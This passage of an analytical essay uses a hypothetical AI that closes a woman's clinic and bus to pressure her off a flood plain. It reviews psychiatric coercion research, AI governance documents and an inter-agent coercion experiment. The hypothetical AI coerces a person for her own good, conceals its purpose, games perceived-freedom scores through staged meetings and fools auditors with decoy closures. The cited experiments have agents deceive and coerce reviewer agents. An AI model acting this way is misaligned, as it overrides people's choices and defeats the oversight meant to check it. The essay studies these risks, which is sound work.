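| Inducement | Offers something extra for agreeing | Offer the relocation grant |
| Threat | Proposes to make the patient worse off for refusing | Say it will close the clinic unless Rosa leaves |
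| Compulsion | Treats the patient whatever he says | Lock Rosa in the driverless bus |

Szmukler and Appelbaum argue that a clinician needs a stronger justification for each increase in the level of pressure. Among the pressures short of compulsion, they count only certain threats as coercion.

*When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive* separates inducements from threats using Wertheimer's moral baseline, which is how the clinician ought to treat the patient. It gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient that he can't leave the hospital unless he takes his medication. This is a threat if the patient came in voluntarily and has a right to leave. It is an offer if a court has committed him for six weeks and the hospital may let him out early on condition that he takes the medication.

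The seven cuts don't fit on any rung, because the first four rungs are things a clinician says to a patient and the fifth is force. *Strategies to promote treatment compliance* (2024), which interviewed relatives of people with serious mental illness, reports the closest match. Besides using the usual pressures, some relatives left the patient no choice, and some changed the social or legal context in which he had to decide. The study also found that inducements were harder to tell from threats when they came from relatives. We should expect this if the distinction depends on a moral baseline, because what a mother owes her adult son is less clear than what a hospital owes its patients.

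### A guard outside the door

*When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive* objects that the ladder covers only what the clinician proposes. It describes Alex, a man with schizophrenia who has agreed to see a psychiatrist but wants to go home afterwards. A security guard takes him to a room containing a bench with straps, like the one six people once tied him to. The psychiatrist says she really thinks he should stay for a while. She has no legal grounds for keeping him and is only trying to persuade him, but he looks at the bench and the guard and agrees to stay. In a second version, a friendly nurse waits with him in an ordinary consulting room. The psychiatrist says the same words, and Alex decides she may have a point.

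The ladder puts both conversations on the bottom rung. The article argues that the psychiatrist coerces Alex in the first one. On its account, A coerces B into doing something if and only if:

- A proposes that B do it;
- B believes that A will otherwise make him worse off than the moral baseline;
- the circumstances justify that belief;
- given the belief, it is understandable that B sees no reasonable alternative.

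A doesn't have to intend any of this, and B's belief can be false as long as it is justified. If Alex had stayed because of a delusion that the psychiatrist would send strangers to attack him, she would not have coerced him.

This account partly fills the gap that Nozick's definition left. By the time the AI asks Rosa whether she will move, she may reasonably expect an eighth cut. If that cut would violate her rights, the question could be coercive even though it contains no threat. The same question would have been harmless before step 1. But if Rosa believed the AI had finished, the question would not be coercive on this account, even though she would have lost just as much.

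The article assumes, without testing it, that most people would judge Alex's two visits differently. In *Persuasion or coercion?* (2022), 227 mental health workers in nine countries discussed examples from the first four rungs and could not agree on which to call informal coercion. Clinicians and patients disagree too. In two earlier studies that *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive* cites, in more than half of the cases where patients reported informal coercion, nurses said they had used only persuasion.

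### The MacArthur studies

When staff and patients describe the same conversation so differently, it helps to measure how the patient felt separately from what the staff did. American researchers did this in the 1990s in the MacArthur studies, named after the foundation that funded them. They asked newly admitted patients four questions: whether their own wishes or other people's had more influence on the admission, how much control they had, whether they chose to come in or someone made them, and how free they felt to do what they wanted. The answers gave a score for *perceived coercion*, or how coerced the patient felt.

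In 1998 Charles Lidz and colleagues compared these scores with what had happened. They studied 433 admissions at two university hospitals, one in Pennsylvania and one in Virginia, and interviewed the patients within 48 hours. Where they could, they also interviewed the admitting clinician and someone else who knew what had happened, usually a relative or friend. In 171 cases they had enough good information to work out the most plausible account. Coders then recorded whether each of nine things had occurred: persuasion, inducement, threats, a show of force, physical force, legal force, orders, deception, and asking what the patient wanted.

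*Clinical Relevance of Informal Coercion in Psychiatric Treatment* (2016) describes these nine as "graduations of coercion", but they aren't ordered from least to most coercive. For example, asking a patient what he wants isn't more coercive than persuading him.

Persuasion was the most common of the nine kinds of pressure. Forty-nine per cent of the patients had experienced at least one of orders, threats, a show of force, legal force or physical force. Legal force, orders, threats and shows of force were all associated with much higher perceived coercion scores. Persuasion, inducements and questions about the patient's wishes, taken together, made no significant difference to these scores.

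So patients do seem to distinguish between kinds of pressure, roughly as we would expect from the ladder. They may also be a better guide than the ladder to cases like Alex's. The coders counted a burly security man outside the admissions office as a show of force, closer to a threat than to actual force, so they would have coded Alex's two visits differently.

The method has a weakness, however. The coders' final accounts generally matched the patients' versions more closely than anyone else's, often because only the patient had been present throughout, and patients who felt coerced may have remembered more threats.

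Lidz and colleagues found that staff and families rarely used force without threats or similar pressures, and usually tried something gentler as well. They suspected that people escalate when a milder method fails, though their data didn't record the order of events. In *Perceived determinants of the use of coercion* (2025), some staff in child and adolescent psychiatry described increasing the pressure step by step until the patient complied, to use as little coercion as necessary. Others said they kept the pressure constant and repeated their arguments until the patient's resistance wore down.

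The second group would probably say they only used persuasion, but a patient who gives in because he is tired of the conversation hasn't been persuaded by the reasons. *Voluntary in quotation marks* (2022), a study based on interviews with service users, shows how easily persuasion turns into giving orders. One patient suggested going for a walk outside and heard only "No you can't, you can't." The MacArthur finding about persuasion therefore shouldn't reassure an AI that plans to bring up floods with Rosa every morning for a year.

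### Being heard

Threats, force, the other pressures and the patient's race together accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in perceived coercion, leaving more than half unexplained. An earlier MacArthur study suggests where some of the rest comes from. It covered 157 patients, 42 per cent of them involuntary, at a state hospital in rural Virginia and a community hospital in Pennsylvania. Perceived coercion was most closely associated with the patient's legal status and with whether he thought that people had respectfully included him in a fair decision. Researchers call the second factor *procedural justice*.

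Legal status alone is a poor guide to whether patients feel coerced. *Factors Associated with Perceived Coercion in Adults Receiving Psychiatric Care* (Lessard-Deschênes, Pariseau-Legault and colleagues, 2025), a review of 143 publications, cites studies in which up to 74 to 80 per cent of involuntary patients felt coerced, as did 22 to 25 per cent of voluntary patients. At least a fifth of the involuntary patients in those studies therefore did not feel coerced. *Consumers' Perceptions of the Fairness and Effectiveness of Mandated Community Treatment* summarises the usual explanation, which is that involuntary patients may not feel very coerced if staff treat them with respect and let them express their preferences. *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation* (2023), a review of interview studies, found that even voluntary patients felt coerced when staff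 left them out of decisions or withheld information.

These studies suggest, but don't prove, that a fair process makes people feel less coerced when their options stay the same. Patients who got a fair hearing may also have faced fewer threats, and patients who resent being in hospital may remember the whole process as unfair. The measures also overlap. *Effect of standardized post-coercion review on subjective coercion* describes a longer German version of the MacArthur questionnaire that adds a score for "process exclusion" to the scores for perceived coercion and negative pressures. On that combined scale, a patient whom nobody consulted counts as more coerced by definition.

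Comparing different programmes has similar problems. *Mental Health Court and Assisted Outpatient Treatment* compared people who had graduated from a mental health court, which offers defendants treatment under a judge's supervision, with people under court-ordered outpatient treatment. The graduates felt that the judge had coerced them less and treated them more fairly. But the samples were small, and graduates are people for whom the programme worked. A better test would give all patients the same legal position and options, and randomly choose which of them got a careful hearing.

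### Housing, money and courts

Most psychiatric patients live outside hospital, where people other than clinicians can also put pressure on them. In 2005 John Monahan and colleagues published a survey of patients at public clinics, about 200 each from Chicago, Durham, San Francisco, Tampa and Worcester. They asked whether anyone had ever used one of four kinds of leverage to keep the patient in treatment. *Violence and Leveraged Community Treatment for Persons With Mental Disorders*, a later paper on a five-city survey, reports a total of 1,011 people.

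| Leverage | City with the lowest share | City with the highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 23% | 40% |
| Criminal charges or sentences | 15% | 30% |
| Court-ordered outpatient treatment | 12% | 20% |
| Money | 7% | 19% |
| At least one of these | 44% | 59% |

Landlords used subsidised housing as leverage, and judges or prosecutors offered leniency to defendants who accepted treatment. When money was the leverage, it was usually disability benefits controlled by a relative or an official representative, who might release them only if the patient kept up treatment. The figures don't represent the whole country, because the cities weren't a random sample and the patients were more severely ill than most people in treatment.

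The figures also don't show how many patients faced a threat. The housing question was whether the patient had ever lived somewhere he *felt* he had to stay in treatment or keep taking medication. To classify a landlord's condition as a threat or an offer, we'd have to know whether the tenant already had a right to the flat. *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive* says that help with housing should be part of standard care. If so, a clinic that gives this help only to patients who take medication is more like Garnett's corrupt pharmacist than a generous donor.

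San Francisco had the highest rates of leverage through housing and the courts but the lowest through money. The share of patients who had experienced any leverage varied much less between cities. Monahan and colleagues thought one kind might partly substitute for another. Likewise, an AI forbidden to use Rosa's rent as leverage might use her bus instead.

### Whether the pressure helps

Clinicians would have a strong argument for pressure if it reliably made patients better. Among nearly 200 outpatients interviewed in San Francisco, those who felt more coerced were more likely to report taking their medication but were less satisfied with their care. Taking medication is only a means to getting better, so trials have looked at later outcomes.

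Burns, Rugkåsa and colleagues (2013), in *Community treatment orders for patients with psychosis (OCTET)*, tested the community treatment order, which England and Wales had introduced in 2008. The order sets conditions, which may include taking medication, for a patient living outside hospital. His doctor can recall him to hospital for up to 72 hours, but nobody may medicate him by force at home. The researchers randomly assigned patients to leave hospital either on an order or on Section 17 leave, an older and usually much shorter arrangement that also allows recall.

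The analysis covered 333 patients. Those assigned to an order spent a median of 183 days under the initial compulsory supervision, compared with 8 days for those assigned to leave. Over the following year, 36 per cent of each group returned to hospital (59 of 166 patients assigned to an order and 60 of 167 assigned to leave). Symptoms and social functioning did not differ between the groups either.

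Every patient in the trial was under some compulsion, so it compared more compulsion with less. Over a quarter of the patients departed from the plan, for instance when a doctor moved someone from leave to an order, but excluding them didn't change the results. Doctors also kept some patients out of the trial because they had already decided to put them on an order, so it may have missed the people whom orders help most.

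Cochrane's *Compulsory community and involuntary outpatient treatment for people with severe mental disorders* (2017) combined OCTET with two American trials that used voluntary care as the comparison, covering 749 people in total. It found no clear effect on readmission, social functioning or quality of life. Its estimate implies that preventing one readmission would take 142 orders, but the true effect could easily be zero or slightly harmful. The estimate for felt coercion was higher among patients under compulsion, but the difference wasn't clear. One American trial found that patients under compulsion were half as likely to become victims of crime. Cochrane couldn't tell whether this came from the compulsion or from more intensive treatment, and rated the evidence as low to moderate in quality.

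Larger reviews that include non-randomised studies reach a similar conclusion. *Temporal patterns and individual characteristics of compulsory treatment orders for mental disorders* (2024) summarises a 2018 review of 41 studies, which found no consistent evidence that compulsory community treatment reduces readmissions or time in hospital. *Psychiatric Risk Governance Across Jurisdictions* (2025) suggests that any benefit may come mainly from requiring services to follow up with the patient. If so, doctors could keep the benefit without the compulsion by promising the follow-up.

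Bull, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the outcomes of Community Treatment Orders*, compared 5,506 people who left hospital in New South Wales on a community treatment order with 9,761 who left for voluntary care. The orders made no significant difference to readmissions overall, and people on them spent more days in hospital. Bull and colleagues conclude that orders lowered the odds of readmission by about a third for people with schizophrenia and similar psychoses. But their methods section describes comparing these patients with people on orders who had other diagnoses, which can't show what the orders did. Patients with these psychoses also had lower odds of readmission in the two groups combined. Even the overall comparison is uncertain, because the health records contained no measure of how ill people were or how much support they had.

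There is less evidence about informal pressure, and what there is doesn't favour it. *Informal Coercion Experienced by Adolescents in Mental Health Care* (2026) reviewed 12 studies and found that the consequences young people described were mostly negative, including damage to their relationships with staff. The young people also described two forms of informal coercion that earlier lists had missed: manipulation, and silencing and exclusion.

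Hospitals have tried to reduce coercion. *Barriers and Facilitators* (2025), a paper on a randomised trial in 55 psychiatric wards, reports that several methods have worked in controlled trials. It adds that the evidence is still mixed, even for favoured methods such as joint crisis plans and training staff to calm conflicts. In a joint crisis plan, patient and staff agree in advance what should happen in a crisis, much as Rosa might tell the AI beforehand when it may push her.

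Pressure is also hard to measure. *Does changing clinicians' attitudes toward self-harm reduce coercive interventions* (2026), a Danish study in which 187 staff took part in training, used monthly counts of coercive interventions. Such counts track restraint and other recorded measures well, but they can miss informal pressure. If a psychiatrist stopped restraining patients and began hinting that refusing treatment could affect their housing applications, the count would fall even though the patients were still under pressure.

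### Feeling free and being free

Suppose two AIs make the same seven cuts. The first posts a notice after each one. The second invites Rosa to a meeting, listens to her for an hour, explains the flood risk, apologises for the inconvenience and then closes the clinic anyway. Based on research on procedural justice, we would expect Rosa to feel less coerced by the second AI, even though both leave her with the same options.

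The meeting could be worth having, because Rosa might change the AI's mind and because it is better to be treated politely. But if the AI has already decided, the meeting changes only how she feels about the result. An AI that scored itself by the four MacArthur questions would have a reason to get better at holding meetings, since that would cost less than keeping clinics open. With enough skill, it might get Rosa to say that she chose freely, that her own wishes mattered most and that she had been in control throughout.

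A low score is therefore weak evidence that an AI hasn't coerced anyone, particularly if the AI can influence the answers. A high score is more useful as a warning, though patients can also feel coerced because of a delusion or a misunderstanding about their rights. *Clinical Relevance of Informal Coercion in Psychiatric Treatment* also says that perceived coercion may not match actual coercion.

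Psychiatric patients also differ from Rosa. Clinicians often justify pressure by saying that illness has impaired the patient's judgement, while Rosa simply disagrees with the AI about how much risk her home is worth. We shouldn't exaggerate this difference, because everyone in OCTET had to be well enough to give informed consent to the trial. Still, a competent adult might resent pressure more than someone who half suspects he is ill, or might find it easier to resist. We can't tell which from the trials of compulsory treatment. Those trials measured whether people returned to hospital, while the AI only needs Rosa to leave her home, so their null results don't mean that the AI's cuts would fail to make her go.

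The biggest difference is how much one party controls. In the five-city survey, a patient's landlord, his judge and the person who managed his money were usually different people, with different aims. A patient whose landlord insisted on treatment could look for another landlord, and in England he could ask a tribunal to end a community treatment order. Rosa's AI can worsen both her home and the places she might move to. No clinician in these studies had nearly that much control, so the studies may well underestimate the effects of such pressure.

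## Rules that would hold an AI to the distinction

Anyone who puts an AI in charge of a region's clinics and buses would want limits on what it can do to Rosa in place before it acts. Courts usually act afterwards, and a questionnaire about how free she felt can mislead. With a useful rule, the AI can work out whether a step is allowed while it is still planning that step, and an outsider can check the answer.

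### Five simple rules

The table applies five rules to the relocation case, assuming the AI skips any step a rule blocks and takes all the others.

| Rule | Steps blocked | Home, village, town, city at the end | Where Rosa goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain her consent to the move | None | 4, 4, 3, 6 | City |
| Make no threats | None | 4, 4, 3, 6 | City |
| No step may take more than 2 points off her best option | None | 4, 4, 3, 6 | City |
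| Her best option may not fall more than 2 points below its starting value | 3 and 5 | 4, 8, 3, 6 | Village |
| She must keep at least two acceptable options | 7 | 4, 4, 5, 6 | City |

A consent rule like Celest-A.I.'s applies only to the move, and by then the cuts have given Rosa good reason to agree. The region could instead require her consent to each cut. She would refuse the first one, but any patient of any clinic could do the same, so the AI could never move a doctor to a district with more sick people.

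A ban on threats allows all seven steps too, and it gives the AI a reason to make cuts without announcing them first. If the AI also enforced traffic laws, the ban would stop it from warning drunk drivers about fines.

The third rule fails because no single step lowers Rosa's best option by more than 2. The AI could continue after step 7 until every option was worth nothing. Yet the rule would also block some large steps that the AI ought to take. If the clinic's roof were about to collapse, and losing the clinic would leave Rosa 3 points worse off, the AI couldn't close it in one step.

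The fourth rule sets a minimum value for Rosa's best option, so it stops the AI at step 3, which would lower that value to 7. To get her to move to the city, the AI would first have to raise the city's value from 6 to 8, so she would lose at most 2 points by moving. But the rule doesn't protect her home itself. An AI that wanted her in the village could take steps 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 and drive her out of a house she valued at 10.

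The order of the steps also affects what the floor blocks. If the AI had ended the bus first and then closed the clinic, the floor would have blocked the rise in insurance prices instead. That would be a bad result if the new price only matched the flood risk, because people on higher ground might have to keep subsidizing Rosa's house. The floor could also make two households with the same flood risk pay different prices. Suppose Rosa's neighbour also values her home at 10 but has no other option worth more than 6. After the clinic closes, the floor stops the AI from raising the neighbour's insurance but lets it raise Rosa's, because Rosa has a sister in the village.

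A floor also preserves any injustice that existed at the start. If a mill owner's best option is worth 10 because he takes water that farmers downstream need, the rule forbids the AI to give them a fair share if that would bring him down to 6. But a tenant whose best option was worth 5 has a floor of 3, so the rule lets the AI leave her with no acceptable option.

The fifth rule blocks only step 7, and by then the city is already Rosa's favourite. The AI could complete all seven steps if it added a second, worse flat in the city that was worth 5 to her. The rule might also forbid too much in an emergency. If a dam were failing and only the city were safe, the AI couldn't close the other three places, because that would leave people with only one acceptable option.

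### A rule about purpose

None of these rules depends on why the AI acts. A sixth could forbid the AI to make an option worse in order to get a competent adult to choose another for her own good, unless she has asked it to. This would block all seven steps. The AI could still charge the true price of flood risk if it would charge the same price to anyone with the same risk, whether or not it wanted them to leave. A city could also still charge drivers to protect other people from traffic.

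The rule forbids some policies that many people support, such as a cigarette tax meant to help smokers quit. Supporters of these taxes would want an exception for measures a legislature has openly adopted. The rule also doesn't protect Rosa if seven separate systems leave her with the same options by accident.

Its main weakness is that an outsider can't observe a purpose directly. An auditor could compare Rosa's clinic with clinics on safe ground that had equally few patients. If the AI closed only the ones on the flood plain, its budget doesn't explain the closures. An AI that expected this check could hide its purpose by also closing a few clinics on safe ground, which would harm more people. The auditor would therefore also need access to the AI's plans and forecasts.

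### London and Heidari's two conditions

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) tries to define acceptable treatment of a person formally. It starts from the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. In the paper's model, a person's freedom is the set of ways of living she could achieve with her resources, abilities and the society around her. Her *real* freedom is the part of that set in which she stays above a minimum level of health, bodily safety, social ties and other basic capabilities.

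The first condition for treating her permissibly is that an interaction must not remove every option from this smaller set. If life in the city meets the minimum, all seven steps satisfy this condition. It is about as demanding as a rule that Rosa must keep one acceptable option.

The second condition concerns her own life goals. After the interaction, she must still have an option at least as good, by her informed and considered values, as every way of living that was unbeaten by any available alternative at the start. If we score each option by Rosa's values with a single number, only her home is unbeaten at the start, with a score of 10. Step 1 breaks the condition because it leaves her with nothing better than 8. Even small losses break the condition, so an AI couldn't get around it by trimming the clinic's hours a few minutes at a time.

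But if each option had a single score, the condition would let the AI ruin the village and the town as long as Rosa's home was still worth 10. London and Heidari avoid this by scoring each life goal separately. Suppose her home scores 8 for the place itself and 2 for family, and the village scores 2 and 6. Neither beats the other on both goals, so the condition protects both. If the AI ended the bus, and the village's family score fell to 4 because fewer relatives could visit, no option would give Rosa as much family life as the village had, so the AI would have broken the condition even though her home still had the highest total.

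Because the condition uses *informed* values, it also distinguishes between two kinds of disagreement about the flood. If Rosa would choose the city once she knew the facts, the AI can make all seven cuts without breaking the condition under the single-number version. If she would still prefer her home, closing the clinic breaks the condition.

London and Heidari treat coercion and unjustified paternalism as different ways of failing a person, although one can be a means to the other. Under their definition, coercion requires force or a threat to make someone worse off, from a party with no independent right to do so. They accept that a threat can be implicit. For example, an older woman may put up with a monitoring device because she knows that a relative will otherwise stop helping her. Rosa might also see an implied threat in the later cuts, but the first few closures would be hard to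 call threats.

Unjustified paternalism better describes what the AI did. It occurs when one agent gives another the set of options it thinks best for her without meeting the conditions that would justify it. London and Heidari's example of justified paternalism is someone who drags a distracted friend off the wrong underground train. He knows where she wants to go, she has made a factual mistake, there is no time to explain, and the tug on her arm does her little harm. The AI had plenty of time to explain. That makes its cuts unjustified even if Rosa has the facts wrong, so a rule against unjustified paternalism would cover her case without anyone having to decide whether the AI coerced her.

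Their other examples include software that a person installs before going out drinking, to stop herself from sending messages she would regret. She starts it herself, and the restriction is short and narrow. Rosa's advance request for a push would need similar limits.

The second condition is too strict for an AI that serves a whole region. Moving a clinic to a district where it would treat twice as many people still takes something from the patients who lose it. London and Heidari largely leave open whose interests an assessment must count. They also describe a person at the time of one interaction and set aside how long a period to consider. They don't intend their model to be used for automatic compliance checks, and they expect mistakes about what another person values to be common. An AI that scored Rosa's considered values for itself could easily decide that she doesn't *really* value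 her home at 10.

### Counting what a person could still do

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that an AI that does what people intend can still leave them with less control over their lives, partly because it can change what they intend. They want preserving human agency to be a separate objective for AI. Their measure of agency adds up the value of all the goals a person could pursue, based on how good each goal is for her and whether she could achieve it.

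If we use Rosa's scores as those values, her total is 31 at the start and 17 at the end. It falls by 2 at every step, including the four that leave her best option unchanged. But if the total were the only test, the AI could make up for all of these losses by improving the city. Raising the city's score to 20 would bring the total back to 31 with her home still at 4.

To prevent this, Mitelut and colleagues multiply a goal's value by a penalty factor if the goal has got worse. They don't fix the factor's size, so this example uses one half. If we treat the seven steps as one change, home, village and town now count for 2, 2 and 1.5, and the total is 11.5. The city would have to be worth 25.5 to make up for the cuts.

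The factor halves the whole remaining value of a goal, however little that value has fallen. Cutting the clinic's hours lowers the value of Rosa's home from 10 to 9.9, which then counts for only 4.95, so her total falls by 5.05. Closing the clinic makes her home count for 4, so her total falls by 6. An AI using this measure would have no reason to split one closure into twenty small cuts. But it would treat a slight change in opening hours almost as seriously as the loss of the clinic, and no public service could work under that rule.

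Mitelut and colleagues want to allow for the possibility that no economic gain could outweigh a loss of agency, but the formula cannot do this with a factor between 0 and 1. A damaged option then never counts for less than nothing, so a large enough gain elsewhere always outweighs it. The factor would have to be negative, but then a larger cut would get a smaller penalty. With a factor of −1, a home that the AI had cut to 8 would count as −8, and one it had cut to 4 would count as −4. A penalty based on the size of the loss would avoid this.

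They tested the general worry in a simple simulation. A simulated person chose 10,000 times among four options with the same average reward. Random outside influences changed how much each option was worth, and the person kept choosing all four about equally often. They then added an AI that recommended whichever option it calculated to be best and nudged the options' values 1/200 as strongly as the random influences did. In the run they illustrate, the person ended up choosing one option almost all the time, even though the AI told no lies and knew exactly what the person valued. When the AI could see only the person's initial values, the narrowing was weaker but still occurred.

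Mitelut and colleagues found that a hard limit on how far the AI could lower an option's value preserved the variety. They call this result trivial because they had built the limit in, but a similar limit would help Rosa. Suppose that no option may fall more than 2 points below its starting value. This blocks steps 2, 4, 5 and 7 and leaves her options at 8, 6, 5 and 6, so she stays at home. The limit works better than a floor under her best option alone, though it also blocks the true insurance price once the clinic has closed. Like that floor, it preserves unjust starting points.

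The simulation shows that small influences can add up, at least in a model with one person and no friends, memory or competing advisers. It doesn't settle who should value the options. Mitelut and colleagues think that AI systems will increasingly have to value them, because people can't foresee the effects of very complex actions. In Rosa's case, the AI that valued her home at 2 would also decide how much she lost when it closed the clinic.

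### What the developers' documents cover

The AI in the relocation case keeps its plan to itself, so a rule about honesty might prohibit its conduct for that reason alone. To test whether a rule also covers the pressure, suppose the AI publishes a truthful notice with every cut. In the first notice, the AI explains that it is closing the clinic because it wants people to move somewhere safer.

*Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it to train them. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, dates its publication to 21 January 2026. Under the constitution, Claude should respect users' right to decide matters within their own lives, and various forms of paternalism are described as disrespectful. The constitution also forbids deception, hidden agendas and manipulation,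 which it defines as influencing people by illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency".

The secretive AI would probably break the rule against hidden agendas, but the open one wouldn't. Open pressure also isn't manipulation if manipulation means bypassing someone's rational agency, because the cuts work only if Rosa compares her options sensibly.

The parts of the document about avoiding harm are more useful to her. In them, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh how likely, severe, widespread and reversible a harm is, and whether Claude would cause it directly. Anthropic also generally holds Claude to a higher standard when it acts without instructions. Closing a clinic would do badly on most of these tests. But Anthropic presents them as considerations, and a benevolent AI would weigh the harm against the lives it expected to save, using its own estimate of the flood.

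Rosa might not be a user in the document's sense either. If the regional government deployed the AI, she could be an outsider whose wellbeing Claude should still care about. Concern for her wellbeing protects her less than a right to decide would, since that concern is the AI's reason for closing the clinic. Anthropic also wrote the document for its general-access models and says that some specialized models don't fully fit it. An AI that ran a region's services could be one of those.

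Anthropic mostly prefers good judgement to strict rules, but says clear rules make the most sense when mistakes would be severe enough, or when an AI's own judgement may not be reliable enough. Both conditions seem to apply to an AI that makes people's lives harder for their own good, since its confidence that it knows what is good for them leads it to apply the pressure.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how its models should behave, including how they should rank conflicting instructions, and calls human safety and human rights paramount. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the company values human autonomy and doesn't want to train models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society.

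This would count against an AI that decided by itself to clear the flood plain. It would help Rosa less if the regional government ordered the cuts, because an AI that refused might then be the one acting on its own view of what is good for society. The commitment to human rights could still protect her, but to apply it, the AI would have to know whether she had a right to the clinic. Applying a moralised theory of coercion requires the same knowledge.

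### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. Two days later, the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on them.

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes a decision she otherwise wouldn't have made. They must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

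Rosa could probably show harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary, says that significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. It lists cumulative effects, duration and reversibility among the factors, so a regulator could consider the seven cuts together without having to ask whether each one was serious. She also did something she otherwise wouldn't have done.

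Rosa's difficulty is with the technique the AI uses to pressure her. The AI that acts openly tells her the truth, and her decision is as well informed as it could be. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the provision as aimed at AI that subtly manipulates people without their noticing, but Rosa knows that her clinic has closed. So Article 5(1)(a) does not seem to cover open, truthful pressure, however much harm it does.

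The guidelines contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an AI system persuades lawfully when it appeals to reason and emotions and explains its objectives and how it works. Wiggin, another law firm, says the distinction depends partly on transparency, consent, compliance with other laws and whether the system is designed to undermine autonomy. Closing a clinic isn't persuasion, even when the AI does it openly, because it doesn't give people an argument. Such closures still aren't banned by Article 5(1)(a), which doesn't prohibit openly making people's options worse.

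Good intentions would not excuse an AI that manipulated someone. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the provision as covering techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and the Commission's guidelines don't require any human to have intended the deception. If the AI falsely told Rosa that the clinic had closed for lack of staff, it could break the law even though it wanted to save her life.

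Article 5(1)(b) might cover some open pressure. It bans harmful AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and doesn't require deception. A disabled neighbour who can't manage without the local clinic would have a better case under it than Rosa, who is a competent adult with a house and a sister nearby.

PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* reports that the legal researcher Théo Antunes lists coercion as a separate form of AI influence that could violate Article 5. But Article 5(1)(a) doesn't name coercion, so a regulator would still have to show that the AI had used one of the techniques it names.

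### Coercion between AI agents

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested experimentally whether one AI agent could get another to do what it wanted by persuasion, deception or coercion. The paper defines coercion as changing the incentives attached to the target's options by threatening and imposing costs. This definition is broader than Nozick's, and it could cover Rosa's closures if imposing costs is enough without a threat.

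In three of the five test settings, the target had to approve or reject a request under written rules. The requests concerned data protection, computer code and a research report, and each contained a deliberate flaw that justified rejecting it. In the fourth setting, two agents negotiated a meeting time for the people they represented. The fifth involved two research agents and tested only persuasion. In the coercion tests, the researchers told the first agent to coerce the target and gave it tools for imposing penalties. They compared the results with runs in which the first agent was not told to exert undue influence.

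The table gives the average rise in approvals, in percentage points, across the three review settings. The first column covers every run in which the agent received the instruction, and the second covers only the runs in which it tried the method and followed its other instructions.

| Method | All instructed runs | Runs with a valid attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Persuasion | 18.9 | 17.7 |
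| Coercion | 5.7 | 15.0 |

Coercion had no detectable effect in the data-protection reviews. In the other two, it raised approvals by about 30 points among valid attempts but by only 14 and 9 points across all instructed runs. Much of that gap arose because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95 per cent of its runs. Smith and colleagues also think the figures for valid attempts overstate coercion's effect.

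Even the smaller figures are hard to attribute to coercion alone. The instructed agent could try again after a rejection, so the target had more chances to approve than in the comparison runs, which ended at the first decision. Agents that made threats usually argued their case as well, and 42 per cent of the coercion runs contained a false claim. No target gave the threats as its reason for approving. When targets rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80 per cent of the time and usually said it had no bearing on their decision.

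In the meeting negotiations, the first agent got its preferred time in 53.5 per cent of runs with coercion, compared with 2.7 per cent without undue influence. A further 44.7 per cent of the coercion runs ended with no meeting, which was worse for both sides. Smith and colleagues treat the 44.7 per cent figure as an upper limit because these runs allowed fewer turns than the others.

We can't infer from these results how people would respond to the same kind of pressure. It affected things that AI agents need to do their work, such as completing a task or scoring well, and the agents may not experience this as harm. A reviewer can also ignore a threat completely, because it has nothing to do with whether the code is safe. Rosa can't ignore her clinic's closure in the same way, because living without a doctor is a good reason to move and she would be wrong to leave it out of her decision.

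The experiments were also short. In the review settings, each agent sent at most four messages, so a target only had to keep refusing until the run ended. Rosa would have to hold out for years against an AI that could keep finding something else to close. The first agent was instructed to get a flawed request through or win a better meeting time, so the tests measure what it could do when told to, not how often an AI that wanted to help people would choose such methods without being told.

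The findings apply more directly if the region appoints a second AI to check the first one's cuts against a rule, because that AI would be a reviewer much like the ones in the experiments. It might recognize and disregard a threat but still approve the closure because the first AI had lied about the clinic's patient numbers. Someone would need to check those numbers independently.
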